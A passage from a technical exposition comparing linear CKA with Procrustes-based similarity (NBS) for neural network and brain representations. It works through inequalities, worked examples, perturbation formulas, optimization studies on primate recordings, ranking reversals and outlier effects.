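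$$\lVert\rho^{1/2}-\sigma^{1/2}\rVert_F^2\;\le\;\lVert\rho-\sigma\rVert_*$$

The left side of Powers–Størmer expands to 2 − 2C, and dividing by 2 completes the proof. Splitting the product ρ^½σ^½ into ρ^¼, ρ^¼σ^¼ and σ^¼ and applying Hölder's inequality for matrices gives a tighter result, C ≥ NBS². So C always lies between NBS² and NBS. For Z and the rectangle, NBS² is 0.5, C is 0.671 and NBS is 0.707.

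These bounds are easy to mistake for bounds on linear CKA, because Harvey and colleagues write C as CKA(K_X^½, K_Y^½). Their CKA function takes kernels as arguments, so C is the CKA with each kernel replaced by its square root. Ordinary CKA code that takes activations will return linear CKA if given K_X^½ and K_Y^½, because the kernel of K^½ is K. Such code can compute C if it is given the fourth roots of the kernels instead.

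The eigenvalues of K are variances along the principal components, and those of K^½ are standard deviations. C therefore stays close to NBS in any number of dimensions, while ordinary CKA gives large variances more weight and can differ greatly from both.

### Does a high CKA force a high NBS?

If the CKA between two layers is close enough to 1, a linear map plus an offset can match them, and how close it must be depends on the dimension. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a result of this kind in *Contravariance Theory*, as part of a theory of why networks that solve the same hard task come to resemble each other. Their theorems assume such a map exists, so they wanted to know when a high CKA guarantees one.

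Their argument first rescales X. Choose τ so that τ²K has the same Frobenius norm as L. The squared distance between the two kernels is then 2‖L‖_F²(1 − CKA), by the formula that writes CKA as a Euclidean distance. The rest is a chain of inequalities:

$$\min_Q\lVert Y-\tau XQ\rVert_F^2\;\le\;\lVert L-\tau^2K\rVert_*\;\le\;\sqrt r\,\lVert L-\tau^2K\rVert_F\;=\;\sqrt{2r(1-\mathrm{CKA})}\;\lVert L\rVert_F$$

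The first step uses the Powers–Størmer inequality and the fact that the best rotation does at least as well as leaving the square roots unrotated. The second uses the norm inequality behind the rank envelope. The rank *r* of the difference L − τ²K is at most the sum of the two layers' widths and always less than the number of inputs. Taking the square root gives Yamins and Nayebi's form of the result, which bounds the alignment error by (2*r*)^¼ ‖L‖_F^½ (1 − CKA)^¼. The error is zero when CKA is exactly 1, but the bound shrinks slowly as CKA approaches 1, because the fourth root means 1 − CKA has to shrink sixteenfold to halve it.

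The bound is easier to read as a statement about NBS. With the best possible scale, the part of Y's squared norm that remains after alignment is 1 − NBS². Dividing the chain by tr L, and using ‖L‖_F/tr L = 1/√PR_Y, gives

$$1-\mathrm{NBS}^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

PR can be the larger of the two participation ratios, since X and Y can swap roles. The requirement is therefore hardest to meet when the kernels differ in many dimensions but have few effective dimensions. If *r* is 100 and PR is 20, a CKA above 0.996 guarantees an NBS of at least 0.9. If *r* is 1,000 and PR is still 20, the guarantee requires a CKA above 0.9996. Few comparisons between separately trained networks could reach such values.

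Yamins and Nayebi also show that the error shrinks with the square root of 1 − CKA, instead of the fourth root, when the ranks stay fixed and the nonzero eigenvalues of the kernels stay above some positive value. The slower fourth-root rate comes from small components. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 barely affects a kernel, but it appears in the activations as its square root, 0.01. When one layer has many such components and the other has none, the kernels look alike even though the activations differ.

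### Does a high NBS force a high CKA?

The most relevant result concerns the Euclidean distance between kernels of trace 1. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that the normalized Procrustes distance limits it on both sides:

$$\frac{\hat d^{\,4}}{R_\Delta}\;\le\;\lVert\rho-\sigma\rVert_F^2\;\le\;\frac{4\hat d^{\,2}-\hat d^{\,4}}{R_\Delta}$$

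R_Δ is the squared nuclear norm of the difference ρ − σ divided by its squared Frobenius norm, and it acts as an effective number of dimensions for that difference. It is at least 2 because the difference has trace zero, so its positive and negative eigenvalues must cancel. A small Procrustes distance therefore forces a small Euclidean distance in any dimension, but the converse holds only when R_Δ is small. The 2024 paper illustrates this with random 50 × 50 kernels and presents the result as a formal version of the joint-optimization finding by Cloos and colleagues.

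Relating this to CKA takes another step, because CKA scales the kernels to Frobenius norm 1 instead of trace 1. The Frobenius norm of ρ is 1/√PR_X, so a kernel of trace 1 with many effective dimensions has a small norm. A small absolute difference between two such kernels may therefore be as large in norm as the kernels themselves, and the angle between them may then be large.

To bring the angle in, note that 1 − CKA² is the squared sine of the angle between ρ and σ. The shortest distance from ρ to the line through σ is ‖ρ‖_F times that sine, and the distance from ρ to σ itself cannot be shorter. So

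$$1-\mathrm{CKA}^2\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\rho-\sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\rho\rVert_F^2}=\mathrm{PR}_X\,\lVert\rho-\sigma\rVert_F^2$$

The quantity 4d̂² − d̂⁴ equals 4(1 − NBS²), and R_Δ is at least 2, so the squared distance is at most 2(1 − NBS²). The same conclusion follows from the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality directly. The positive eigenvalues of ρ − σ add up to half its nuclear norm and so do the negative ones in absolute value, so the sum of all their squares is at most half the squared nuclear norm. With the roles of X and Y swapped as well, the result is

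$$1-\mathrm{CKA}^2\;\le\;2\,\min(\mathrm{PR}_X,\mathrm{PR}_Y)\,(1-\mathrm{NBS}^2)$$

For the rectangle and the square, the left side is 0.265 and the right side is 0.294, so the bound can be close to equality. But it weakens as the number of effective dimensions grows. At an NBS of 0.95, it rules out no values once both participation ratios exceed about 5.

When the participation ratios are large, another route does better. Scale X and Y to norm 1 and align them, so that ‖X − Y‖_F² = 2 − 2·NBS. The difference XXᵀ − YYᵀ is the average of (X − Y)(X + Y)ᵀ and its transpose, so its Frobenius norm is at most ‖X − Y‖_F times the largest singular value of X + Y. The largest eigenvalue of a kernel cannot exceed its Frobenius norm, which makes the largest singular value of X at most PR_X^(−¼), and likewise for Y. With PR now the smaller participation ratio, these facts combine to

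$$1-\mathrm{CKA}^2\;\le\;8\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}\;(1-\mathrm{NBS})$$

For layers with 100 effective dimensions, this inequality guarantees a CKA of at least 0.9 once NBS reaches 0.998, while the previous one guarantees it only once NBS reaches 0.9995. This bound still depends on the dimension, but less strongly.

### Two extreme pairs

Two pairs of layers show that there is no dimension-free bound between NBS and CKA in either direction. In both pairs, Y is X with some principal components removed, so the singular values of XᵀY are the variances of the remaining components. NBS is the square root of the share of variance kept, and CKA is the square root of the same share computed with squared variances.

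In the first pair, half of X's variance lies in one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions. Y keeps only the single direction. NBS is √0.5 = 0.707. The squared variances are 0.25 for the large direction and 100 · 0.005² = 0.0025 for all the others together, so CKA is √(0.25/0.2525) = 0.995. Y lacks half of X's variance and 100 of its 101 dimensions, but CKA is only 0.5% below its maximum of 1. The bound derived from Yamins and Nayebi's chain is nearly exact here, since it limits 1 − NBS² to at most 0.503 and the actual value is 0.5.

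In the second pair, one direction holds 10% of X's variance and 10,000 equal directions share the remaining 90%. Y is X with the large direction deleted. NBS is √0.9 = 0.949, the same as for the rectangle and the square. But the deleted direction contributes 0.01 to X's sum of squared variances, while the other 10,000 together contribute only 0.000081, so CKA is 0.09.

| Pair | PR_X | PR_Y | R | CKA | NBS |
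|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and square | 1.47 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.857 | 0.949 |
| One shared direction, nine separate ones each | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spread-out half deleted | 3.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.707 |
| One large direction deleted | 99.2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.949 |

How much CKA and NBS differ in these two pairs depends on the number of equal directions, which is 100 in the first pair and 10,000 in the second. In the first pair, CKA is 0.953 if the deleted half of the variance is spread over 10 directions and 0.9995 if it is spread over 1,000, while NBS stays at 0.707. In the second pair, where the deleted direction holds 10% of the variance, CKA is 0.67 if 100 equal directions remain and 0.27 if 1,000 remain, while NBS stays at 0.949.

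The gap can be made as wide as one likes by also changing how the variance is split. In the first pair, giving the single direction 1% of the variance instead of half lowers NBS to 0.1, while CKA still approaches 1 as the rest spreads over more directions. In the second pair, giving the large direction 1% instead of 10% raises NBS to 0.995, while CKA still approaches 0. So a value below 1 for either score, however high, doesn't guarantee a minimum above 0 for the other that holds in every dimension.

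The second pair is less realistic than the first. It needs more than 10,000 inputs, at least 10,001 neurons and nearly equal variances, while the first needs only one strong direction and a long tail of weak ones.

### Joint optimization on one neural recording

Real data may occupy only part of the range that the inequalities allow. Cloos and colleagues tested this by searching for datasets with prescribed scores. Their reference was a recording from the frontal eye field, a cortical region involved in eye movements, in monkeys judging either the color or the motion of a cloud of dots. It contained the responses of 1,220 neurons, averaged over trials of the same kind, in 42 conditions and 11 time steps. They kept the 278 principal components that explain 99% of the variance.

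They then chose a target for the angular Procrustes score and one for CKA. Starting from random noise, they used gradient descent to adjust a synthetic dataset, minimizing the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores and their targets. They repeated this for a grid of targets, recorded all the scores along the way, and drew the boundary of the region the runs reached. In that region, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA came with a wide range of angular Procrustes scores. Likewise, a high angular Procrustes score came with a high score for ordinary linear regression, without regularization or cross-validation, but the reverse did not hold.

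The inequalities may explain the asymmetry that Cloos and colleagues found. The reference recording X was the same in every run, so its participation ratio PR_X was fixed, and 1 − CKA² ≤ 2·PR_X·(1 − NBS²) held for every synthetic dataset the search could produce. If X has few effective dimensions, a high NBS forces a high CKA. If X also has a long tail of small components, CKA can be high while NBS is low, as in the pair that lost its spread-out half. A reference with both properties would produce the asymmetry.

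The scale of each score also affects how far it limits the other. The angular Procrustes score is 1 − (2/π)·arccos(NBS), so a score of 0.9 means an angle of 9° and an NBS of 0.988. For a reference with 5 effective dimensions, this guarantees a CKA of at least 0.87. CKA doesn't use an arccosine, so a CKA of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26° between the kernels and is much easier to reach.

Cloos and colleagues state the result only for this dataset, and it need not hold for a different list of variances. For example, if a reference has one direction that holds 2.4% of the variance and 10,000 equal directions that share the rest, deleting the one direction gives an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 and a CKA of 0.37. With 277 equal directions instead, for a total of 278 as in the recording, the same deletion leaves CKA at 0.92, so a search around a reference of that size had much less room to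 find a counterexample of this kind. Such a search can also miss combinations of scores that exist, because failing to reach one by gradient descent from random noise doesn't prove that it is impossible.

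## How each score weighs large and small principal components

Deleting 100 weak directions that together held half of a layer's variance left CKA at 0.995 but lowered NBS to 0.707. The scores differ because NBS adds the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds their squares. A singular value 10 times as large as another counts 10 times as much in NBS and 100 times as much in CKA.

### Layers with the same singular vectors

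Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simplified case, in which two representations have the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values. Write *a*₁, *a*₂, … for the singular values of X and *b*₁, *b*₂, … for those of Y. The singular values of XᵀY are then the products *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ, and the scores reduce to

$$d(X,Y)^2=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i a_i^2b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}}$$

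A difference of 2 between two corresponding singular values adds 4 to the squared Procrustes distance, whether the values are 4 and 2 or 102 and 100. For example, once we swap the square's neurons, the corresponding singular values of the rectangle and the square differ by 0 and 2, so the squared distance is 0² + 2² = 4, as before. CKA uses products of squared singular values, so it depends mostly on the largest ones.

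Suppose X has one singular value of 10 and five of 3, while Y has one of 10 and five of 1. The weak components hold 31% of X's variance but only 5% of Y's. NBS is 0.932 and CKA is 0.985, so CKA is much closer to its maximum of 1, even though the weak components' singular values are three times as large in X as in Y.

Layers from separately trained networks do not share singular vectors, so this case only suggests what happens in practice. A formula by Kornblith and colleagues covers the general case for CKA. Let uᵢ be the *i*-th left singular vector of X, which is the pattern of activity that component *i* shows across the inputs, scaled to length 1. Let λᵢ be that component's squared singular value, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

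$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Before normalization, linear CKA is a sum over all pairs of components, one from each layer. Each pair contributes the squared overlap of its patterns, multiplied by both variances. Canonical correlation analysis weights the same squared overlaps equally. NBS has no general formula of this kind, because the nuclear norm does not split into separate contributions from pairs of components.

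### Replacing one component with noise

Cloos and colleagues found a case in which both scores do split up. They take a dataset X and separate it into its projections onto the principal components. They then replace the projection onto component *k* with Gaussian noise of the same variance and leave the rest alone. The scores between X and the altered copy Y fall by approximately

$$1-\mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad 1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

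NBS therefore loses an amount proportional to the component's variance, and CKA loses an amount proportional to the square of that variance.

The proof for CKA starts from the double sum. X and Y have the same variances, and their activity patterns differ only in the *k*-th component. The patterns of different components are perpendicular, so each unchanged component overlaps only with itself and contributes λᵢ² to the sum. If the noise is nearly perpendicular to all of X's patterns, component *k* contributes almost nothing. The denominator is still Σλᵢ², so CKA is approximately 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ².

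For NBS, XᵀY can be written in the basis of the principal components. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the singular value of component *i* of X times the singular value of component *j* of Y times the overlap of their patterns. This matrix has λᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, except in column *k*, where the noise makes the entries small. Setting that column to zero leaves a diagonal matrix whose nuclear norm is the sum of the remaining λᵢ.

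The rectangle gives an exact example. Its short side comes from the second neuron, whose centered activations are (1, −1, 1, −1). Replacing them with (1, −1, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to both of the original activation patterns, swaps the third and fourth inputs without changing the rectangle's shape. The short side accounts for 4/20 of the variance, so NBS falls by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8. CKA falls by only 16/272, from 1 to 0.941.

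In general the noise overlaps slightly with the old patterns. Cloos and colleagues argue that these overlaps are small when there are many inputs, and the average squared overlap with any one pattern is about 1/(*n* − 1). But many small overlaps can add up when a layer has nearly as many components as inputs. In the extreme case, the variance is equal in all *n* − 1 available directions and the noise is a mixture of the old patterns. NBS then falls by only about 0.59 times the predicted amount, whereas CKA still falls by almost exactly the predicted amount. The formula for NBS is therefore most reliable when there are many more inputs than components.

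Cloos and colleagues tested the formulas on recordings from five experiments in which nonhuman primates judged moving dots (two experiments), reached for targets, or viewed pictures of objects or textures. When the researchers replaced one component at a time, CKA followed the predicted quadratic curve and NBS followed the predicted straight line.

The table applies the formulas to a layer whose five components hold 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the variance. It also includes the rescaled angular versions of both scores.

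| Share of variance replaced by noise | CKA | NBS | Angular CKA | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.171 | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| 25% | 0.856 | 0.75 | 0.654 | 0.540 |
| 10% | 0.977 | 0.90 | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| 4% | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.945 | 0.819 |
| 1% | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 0.986 | 0.910 |

CKA is below NBS only in the top row. CKA falls by the participation ratio (PR) times the square of a component's share of the variance, while NBS falls by the share itself, so CKA falls more exactly when the share exceeds 1/PR. Here PR is 2.3, so the threshold is 43%. For comparing these scores, a "large" component is therefore one that holds more than 1/PR of the variance. In a layer with a PR of 50, a component with 3% of the variance would count as large.

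Trained networks often have a few components above this threshold and a long tail below it. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how CKA changes from layer to layer in chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The top three principal components largely reproduced the pattern, including sharp drops at layers 4 and 12, but the match disappeared when the comparison included the top ten. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, deleted the leading component of a representation and found that CKA with the original fell to 0.27. After a deletion, CKA is the square root of the share of Σλᵢ² that remains, so the leading component held about 93% of that sum.

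### What the arccosine changes

The angular Procrustes score depends on the arccosine of NBS, which is very steep near 1. If NBS is 1 − ε for a small ε, the angle is about √(2ε) radians, so a small component lowers the score in proportion to the square root of its variance. For example, a component with 1% of the variance lowers NBS by 0.01, giving an angle of 8.1°, or 9% of a right angle, so the angular score falls by 0.09. Far from 1, the arccosine is almost straight, so the score falls roughly linearly for large components, as Cloos and colleagues also observed in the recordings.

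Taking the arccosine of CKA has a similar effect. For small components, it turns the quadratic dependence on variance into a linear one, so angular CKA is more sensitive to them than CKA is, but still less sensitive than angular Procrustes.

### Optimizing random data towards a recording

Cloos and colleagues also asked which principal components a dataset has to match to get a high score. They started with Gaussian noise Y and adjusted it by gradient descent to raise a single score against the reference X until it came close to 1. As the score rose, they used linear regression to predict each principal component of X from Y, and recorded the share of that component's variance that the regression explained.

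The first experiment used a two-dimensional reference modeled on a recording from prefrontal cortex. It represented the activity of two neurons over time in six conditions, which encoded a monkey's choice and the coherence of the moving dots. When Y was optimized for angular Procrustes, it picked up both principal components as the score rose. When it was optimized for CKA, angular CKA or linear regression, the weaker component appeared only at high scores. The next experiment varied the variance of the weaker component. When the two variances were equal, Y picked up both components at about the same time under every score. As the variances became less equal, the weaker component appeared later under CKA and linear regression.

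CKA can be high even when one component is missing. Flattening the rectangle onto its long axis removes the short side, which carried 20% of the variance, but CKA between the original and flattened rectangles is still 0.970. NBS is 0.894 and the angular Procrustes score is 0.705.

The gradients also help to explain the order in which components appear. Ignoring the denominators, the gradient of CKA with respect to Y is 2KY, which strengthens whatever Y already has along each component of X in proportion to that component's variance. The gradient of NBS is XQ, where Q is the rotation that best aligns X with Y, so it contains every component of X at its own singular value. If one component has 50% of the variance and another has 1%, the initial gradient towards the larger one is 50 times as strong under CKA and about 7 times as strong under NBS. Under CKA the advantage then compounds, because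 the gradient towards a component grows as Y matches it better.

Brain recordings showed the same pattern. For each component, Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which the explained variance was halfway between its starting value and its maximum. In the prefrontal recording, a component with about 1% of the variance reached this point at a much lower score under angular Procrustes than under CKA. The recordings from the frontal eye field and from inferior temporal cortex, a visual area that responds to objects, showed similar differences. Components also reached this point at lower scores under angular CKA than under CKA, but largely because the two measures give the same datasets different scores. Their gradients point in the same direction, so a small-step ascent on either would pass through the same datasets.

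As a control, they replaced the recordings with random Gaussian numbers that had the same variance along each principal component, and the curves barely changed. The score at which a component appears therefore depends mostly on the variances and reveals little that is specific to the brain area, so a researcher can estimate from the reference's variances alone which components a model must match to reach a given score.

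### Task information at high scores

Missing a weak component matters if the component carries information about the task. To test this, Cloos and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the optimized datasets at each stage and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on the recording. The classifiers had to decode, for example, whether a monkey was attending to color or motion, which of eight directions it was reaching in, or which of eight categories an object belonged to.

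A good score was defined as the one at which the optimized data contained 90% of the recording's decodable task information. This score varied with the measure and the dataset. For the prefrontal recording, the good scores of six measures ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1. To count as good, the angular Procrustes score had to exceed about 0.5 for that recording and about 0.8 for the frontal eye field recording.

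For the frontal eye field, classifiers did not decode the attention cue nearly as accurately from data optimized for CKA as from the recording, even with CKA near 1. The same was true of data optimized for linear regression without regularization or cross-validation. Cloos and colleagues compared CKA and angular Procrustes directly in an earlier, shorter version of the paper, using data from the same experiment. Classifiers decoded every task variable less accurately from the optimized data than from the recording at a CKA of 0.9, but equally accurately at an angular Procrustes score of 0.9.

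That comparison favors Procrustes partly because 0.9 is a stricter requirement for angular Procrustes than for CKA. The failure near a CKA of 1 is harder to attribute to this difference in scale, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the top few components do not hold all the task information. When they projected the recordings onto the leading components, they needed at least several components to decode the task variables as well as they could from the full data.

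As Cloos and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments cannot fully separate the effects of the scores from those of the optimizer. Gradient descent starts from noise and follows a particular path, and other datasets with the same CKA may well contain the weak components. The perturbation formulas, which do not involve an optimizer, also show that CKA gives weak components little weight. It is still uncertain how often real models resemble the optimized data. Networks are trained on tasks, not to maximize CKA with monkey brain recordings, and task training alone may lead them to encode the task variables.

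### When small components are noise

CKA's low weight on small components can be an advantage if those components are noise. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, mainly share the directions with the largest variance. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, one for each class. If the remaining directions differ between training runs without affecting what the networks do, a score that counts them heavily will exaggerate how much equivalent networks differ. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that canonical correlation analysis may give too much weight to components that mostly reflect the random starting weights.

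On this view, if the 100 weak directions are noise, the two layers with a CKA of 0.995 and an NBS of 0.707 are the same for practical purposes, and CKA is the more accurate score.

When a model is compared with brain recordings, a score that gives the weaker principal components more weight may penalize the model for failing to match directions that the brain area does not have. This is because recording only some of the neurons can make the principal components of the sample poor estimates of those of the whole population. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) distinguishes this error, which remains after averaging over trials, from trial-to-trial noise, which averaging reduces.

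CKA discounts noise only when the noise is weak compared with the main components. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a representation of *k* dimensions and a copy with irrelevant noise added in many directions. As the noise comes to dominate the copy's variance, the CKA between them falls to at most about √(*k*/*P*), where *P* is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1, although the copy still contains the whole original. The same limit applies to NBS because the copy's kernel approaches a multiple of the identity matrix.

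A component's small size is also an unreliable sign that it is noise. Removing the weakest components of the prefrontal recording slightly improved decoding, which suggests that they were partly noise. But in the frontal eye field, the data with a CKA score near 1 still lacked task information. In the language model BERT, deleting weak components lowers a probe's accuracy.

Researchers who believe that the weakest components are noise can delete them before computing a Procrustes distance, which makes the cutoff an explicit choice that others can vary. Cloos and colleagues did this for two of the recordings, keeping the components that explained 99% of the variance. CKA has no cutoff and weights each component by its size relative to the others. Kornblith and colleagues suggested that other weights on the overlaps between components might suit some settings better than CKA's.

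## How the two scores come to rank the same pairs in opposite orders

NBS weights each component in proportion to its variance, while CKA weights it by the variance squared. The two scores can therefore rank two candidates in opposite orders when one differs from the reference in its largest component and the other differs in several small ones.

### One reversal worked through

Suppose a reference layer A has variances (8, 1, 1, 1, 1) along its five principal components, where "variance" means the squared singular value without the constant factor. Candidate B keeps the largest component and loses the other four, so its variances are (8, 0, 0, 0, 0). Candidate C keeps all five but reduces the largest variance from 8 to 2, giving (2, 1, 1, 1, 1). Matching components have the same pattern of activity across the inputs in all three layers.

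Because the patterns match, each singular value of a cross-covariance matrix is the square root of the product of two matching variances. The matrix for A and B has only one, √(8 · 8) = 8. The matrix for A and C has five, one equal to √(8 · 2) = 4 and four equal to 1.

The kernels have squared Frobenius norms of 64 + 4 = 68 for A, 64 for B and 4 + 4 = 8 for C, so the CKA values are:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{64}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{64}}=0.970,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A,C)=\frac{16+1+1+1+1}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{8}}=0.857$$

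The total variances are 12, 8 and 6, so the NBS values are:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(A,B)=\frac{8}{\sqrt{12\cdot 8}}=0.816,\qquad \mathrm{NBS}(A,C)=\frac{4+1+1+1+1}{\sqrt{12\cdot 6}}=0.943$$

CKA ranks B as closer to A than C is, while NBS ranks C as closer. The normalized Procrustes distances from A agree with NBS, at 0.606 for B and 0.338 for C. A's largest component holds 67% of its variance but 94% of its sum of squared variances. B lacks A's other components, so it loses a third of the variance that NBS compares but only 6% of the sum of squared variances that CKA compares.

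Whether B or C is closer to the original in practice depends on how a later stage uses the activations. If a task requires the sign of the activity along one of the four small directions, C works because it keeps that activity unchanged, but B has none of it, so a classifier using B does no better than chance. If the task requires the sign along the large direction, both work. B keeps that activity unchanged and C halves it, which matters only if the later stage is sensitive to size, for example because its weights are fixed or noise enters after this layer.

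A readout with fixed weights that copies the activity along one direction has a squared error on C of (√8 − √2)² = 2 for the large direction and 0 for each small one. On B, its squared error is 0 for the large direction and 1 for each small one. The totals, 2 for C and 4 for B, are the squared unnormalized Procrustes distances. The Procrustes ranking suits someone who cares about all five directions, and the CKA ranking suits someone who believes the small ones don't matter.

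### The general condition

The identity that links the scores gives the exact condition for a reversal. Write g for NBS²/CKA, which equals R/√(PR_X PR_Y), with R the effective number of pairings between the two layers. When B leads on CKA, the order flips if CKA · g is larger for C, or equivalently if

$$1<\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)}{\mathrm{CKA}(A,C)}<\frac{g(A,C)}{g(A,B)}$$

In the example, g is 0.687 for B and 1.037 for C. B's CKA is 1.13 times C's, but C's g is 1.51 times B's, which more than offsets B's higher CKA and puts C ahead.

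The reference's participation ratio appears in both values of g and cancels from their ratio, which therefore depends only on each candidate's R/√PR, where PR is the candidate's participation ratio. If two candidates have the same R/√PR, both scores rank them in the same order. If their values differ by 50%, Procrustes distance may reverse a CKA lead of less than 50%.

The table adds a third candidate, W, which has the same five directions as A with equal variance in each. Whitening activations, a preprocessing step, produces such a layer.

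| Candidate | Variances | PR | R with A | g | CKA with A | NBS with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.687 | 0.970 | 0.816 |
| C | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.037 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| W | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.89 | 1.194 | 0.651 | 0.882 |

The order from most to least similar to A is B, C, W by CKA and C, W, B by NBS. W scores far lower than B on CKA, even though W has every direction of A and B has only one of them.

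### Losing one large direction or several small ones

The perturbation formulas give a simpler rule when noise destroys some components and leaves the rest intact. Suppose one candidate has lost a single direction of variance *v*, and another has lost *k* directions of smaller variance *w* each. The fall in NBS is proportional to *v* for one and *kw* for the other. The fall in CKA is proportional to *v*² and *kw*². The candidate that lost the large direction ranks higher on NBS when *v* < *kw*, and lower on CKA when *v*² > *kw*². Both hold when

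$$\frac vw<k<\left(\frac vw\right)^2$$

Suppose the reference has one direction with variance *v* = 3 and *k* = 4 directions with variance *w* = 1, so the total variance is 7 and the sum of squared variances is 13. Losing the large direction gives an NBS of 1 − 3/7 = 0.571 and a CKA of 1 − 9/13 = 0.308. Losing the four small directions gives an NBS of 0.429 and a CKA of 0.692, so NBS is higher for the first candidate and CKA is higher for the second. With *v* and *w* fixed, the candidates tie on NBS at *k* = 3 and on CKA at *k* = 9. Beyond *k* = 9, both scores are lower for the candidate that loses the small directions.

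The range widens quickly as *v* grows relative to *w*. If *v* is less than about 1.41 times *w*, the range contains no whole number, so this kind of reversal can't happen. If *v* is 10 times *w*, every *k* from 11 to 99 produces one. When the lost components differ in size, a reversal depends on the sum of the lost variances and the sum of their squares.

The rule is approximate for noise but exact for deleted components, because both scores are then square roots of the shares that remain, and taking square roots doesn't change the order.

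Such cases are easy to find when variances decline gradually. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* models neural data with variances that fall as a power of the component's rank, somewhat faster than 1/*i*. If 100 components have variances that fall as exactly 1/*i*, a copy that keeps only the top component has a CKA of 0.782 and an NBS of 0.439 with the original. A copy that lacks only the top component has a CKA of 0.623 and an NBS of 0.898, so the two scores rank the copies in opposite orders. With 1/*i* variances, this reversal appears once there are at least four components. It also appears with steeper declines, up to roughly *i* to the power −1.7, if the tail is long enough.

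### Dominant directions and outlying inputs

A single extreme input can also create a dominant direction. Moving one input far from the others adds a principal component whose activity is close to zero everywhere except at that input. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyzed a more general case. They copy a representation X, leave a subset S of the inputs in place and move all the others by a distance *c* in one common direction. As *c* grows, linear CKA between X and the copy tends to

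$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X}$$

where ρ is the fraction of inputs in S and x̄_S is their mean activation. Setting S to one input covers the outlier, because after centering, moving every input but one is the same as moving that one the opposite way. ρ is then 1/*n*, and the limit is tiny for a dataset of ordinary size.

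Procrustes distance has the same weakness when *c* is very large. The copy is then effectively one-dimensional, so R and the copy's participation ratio are both 1. By the identity, NBS² tends to the expression above without the factor √PR_X. For one outlier of average original length among 10,000 inputs, NBS falls towards 0.01.

The scores differ in how soon they fall. Suppose the outlier moves in a direction that no other input uses, and adds a fraction *f* of the original total variance. With many inputs,

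$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+f^2\,\mathrm{PR}_X}},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+f}}$$

CKA is lower than NBS once *f* exceeds 1/PR_X. With a participation ratio of 20 and *f* = 0.25, CKA is 0.667 and NBS is 0.894. A copy that has no outlier but has lost 40% of its variance, which was spread equally over 1,000 weak directions, has a CKA of 0.998 and an NBS of 0.775. CKA therefore ranks the copy with one displaced input below the truncated copy, while NBS ranks them in the opposite order.

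Moving a whole group of inputs has a stronger effect. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 more from a second unit cube whose center was 1.1 away along one axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, but CKA with the original quickly dropped below 0.2. They did not compute a Procrustes distance. Calculated from the definitions, CKA is about 0.22 and NBS is about 0.90 at a translation of 10. The gap is wide because the variance within the cubes is spread almost evenly across the 1,000 dimensions, giving a participation ratio of about 990.

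The test was repeated on the layer before the output of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the representations of a set of images without crossing the boundaries between classes lowered CKA to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but only when it moved much farther, as expected when its contribution to the variance is divided among tens of thousands of inputs.

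Such shifts can also arise in training. Davari and colleagues fine-tuned a network to raise the CKA between all its layers while preserving its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%, and in the last hidden layer a visible group of points from one class moved away from the rest. The researchers recommend using several measures together and suggest Procrustes as a useful addition. This is good advice for moderate shifts, where the two scores diverge, but Procrustes does little to guard against an extreme outlier.

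### Scale and sample size

Some disagreements come from overall size rather than the weighting of components, because the unnormalized distance depends on both, as the half-size copy of the rectangle showed. This distance puts C closer to A than B is, as NBS does, but multiplying all of C's activations by a number below 2/3 or above 2 reverses that order. CKA and an unnormalized distance may therefore agree only because of the scale of the activations.

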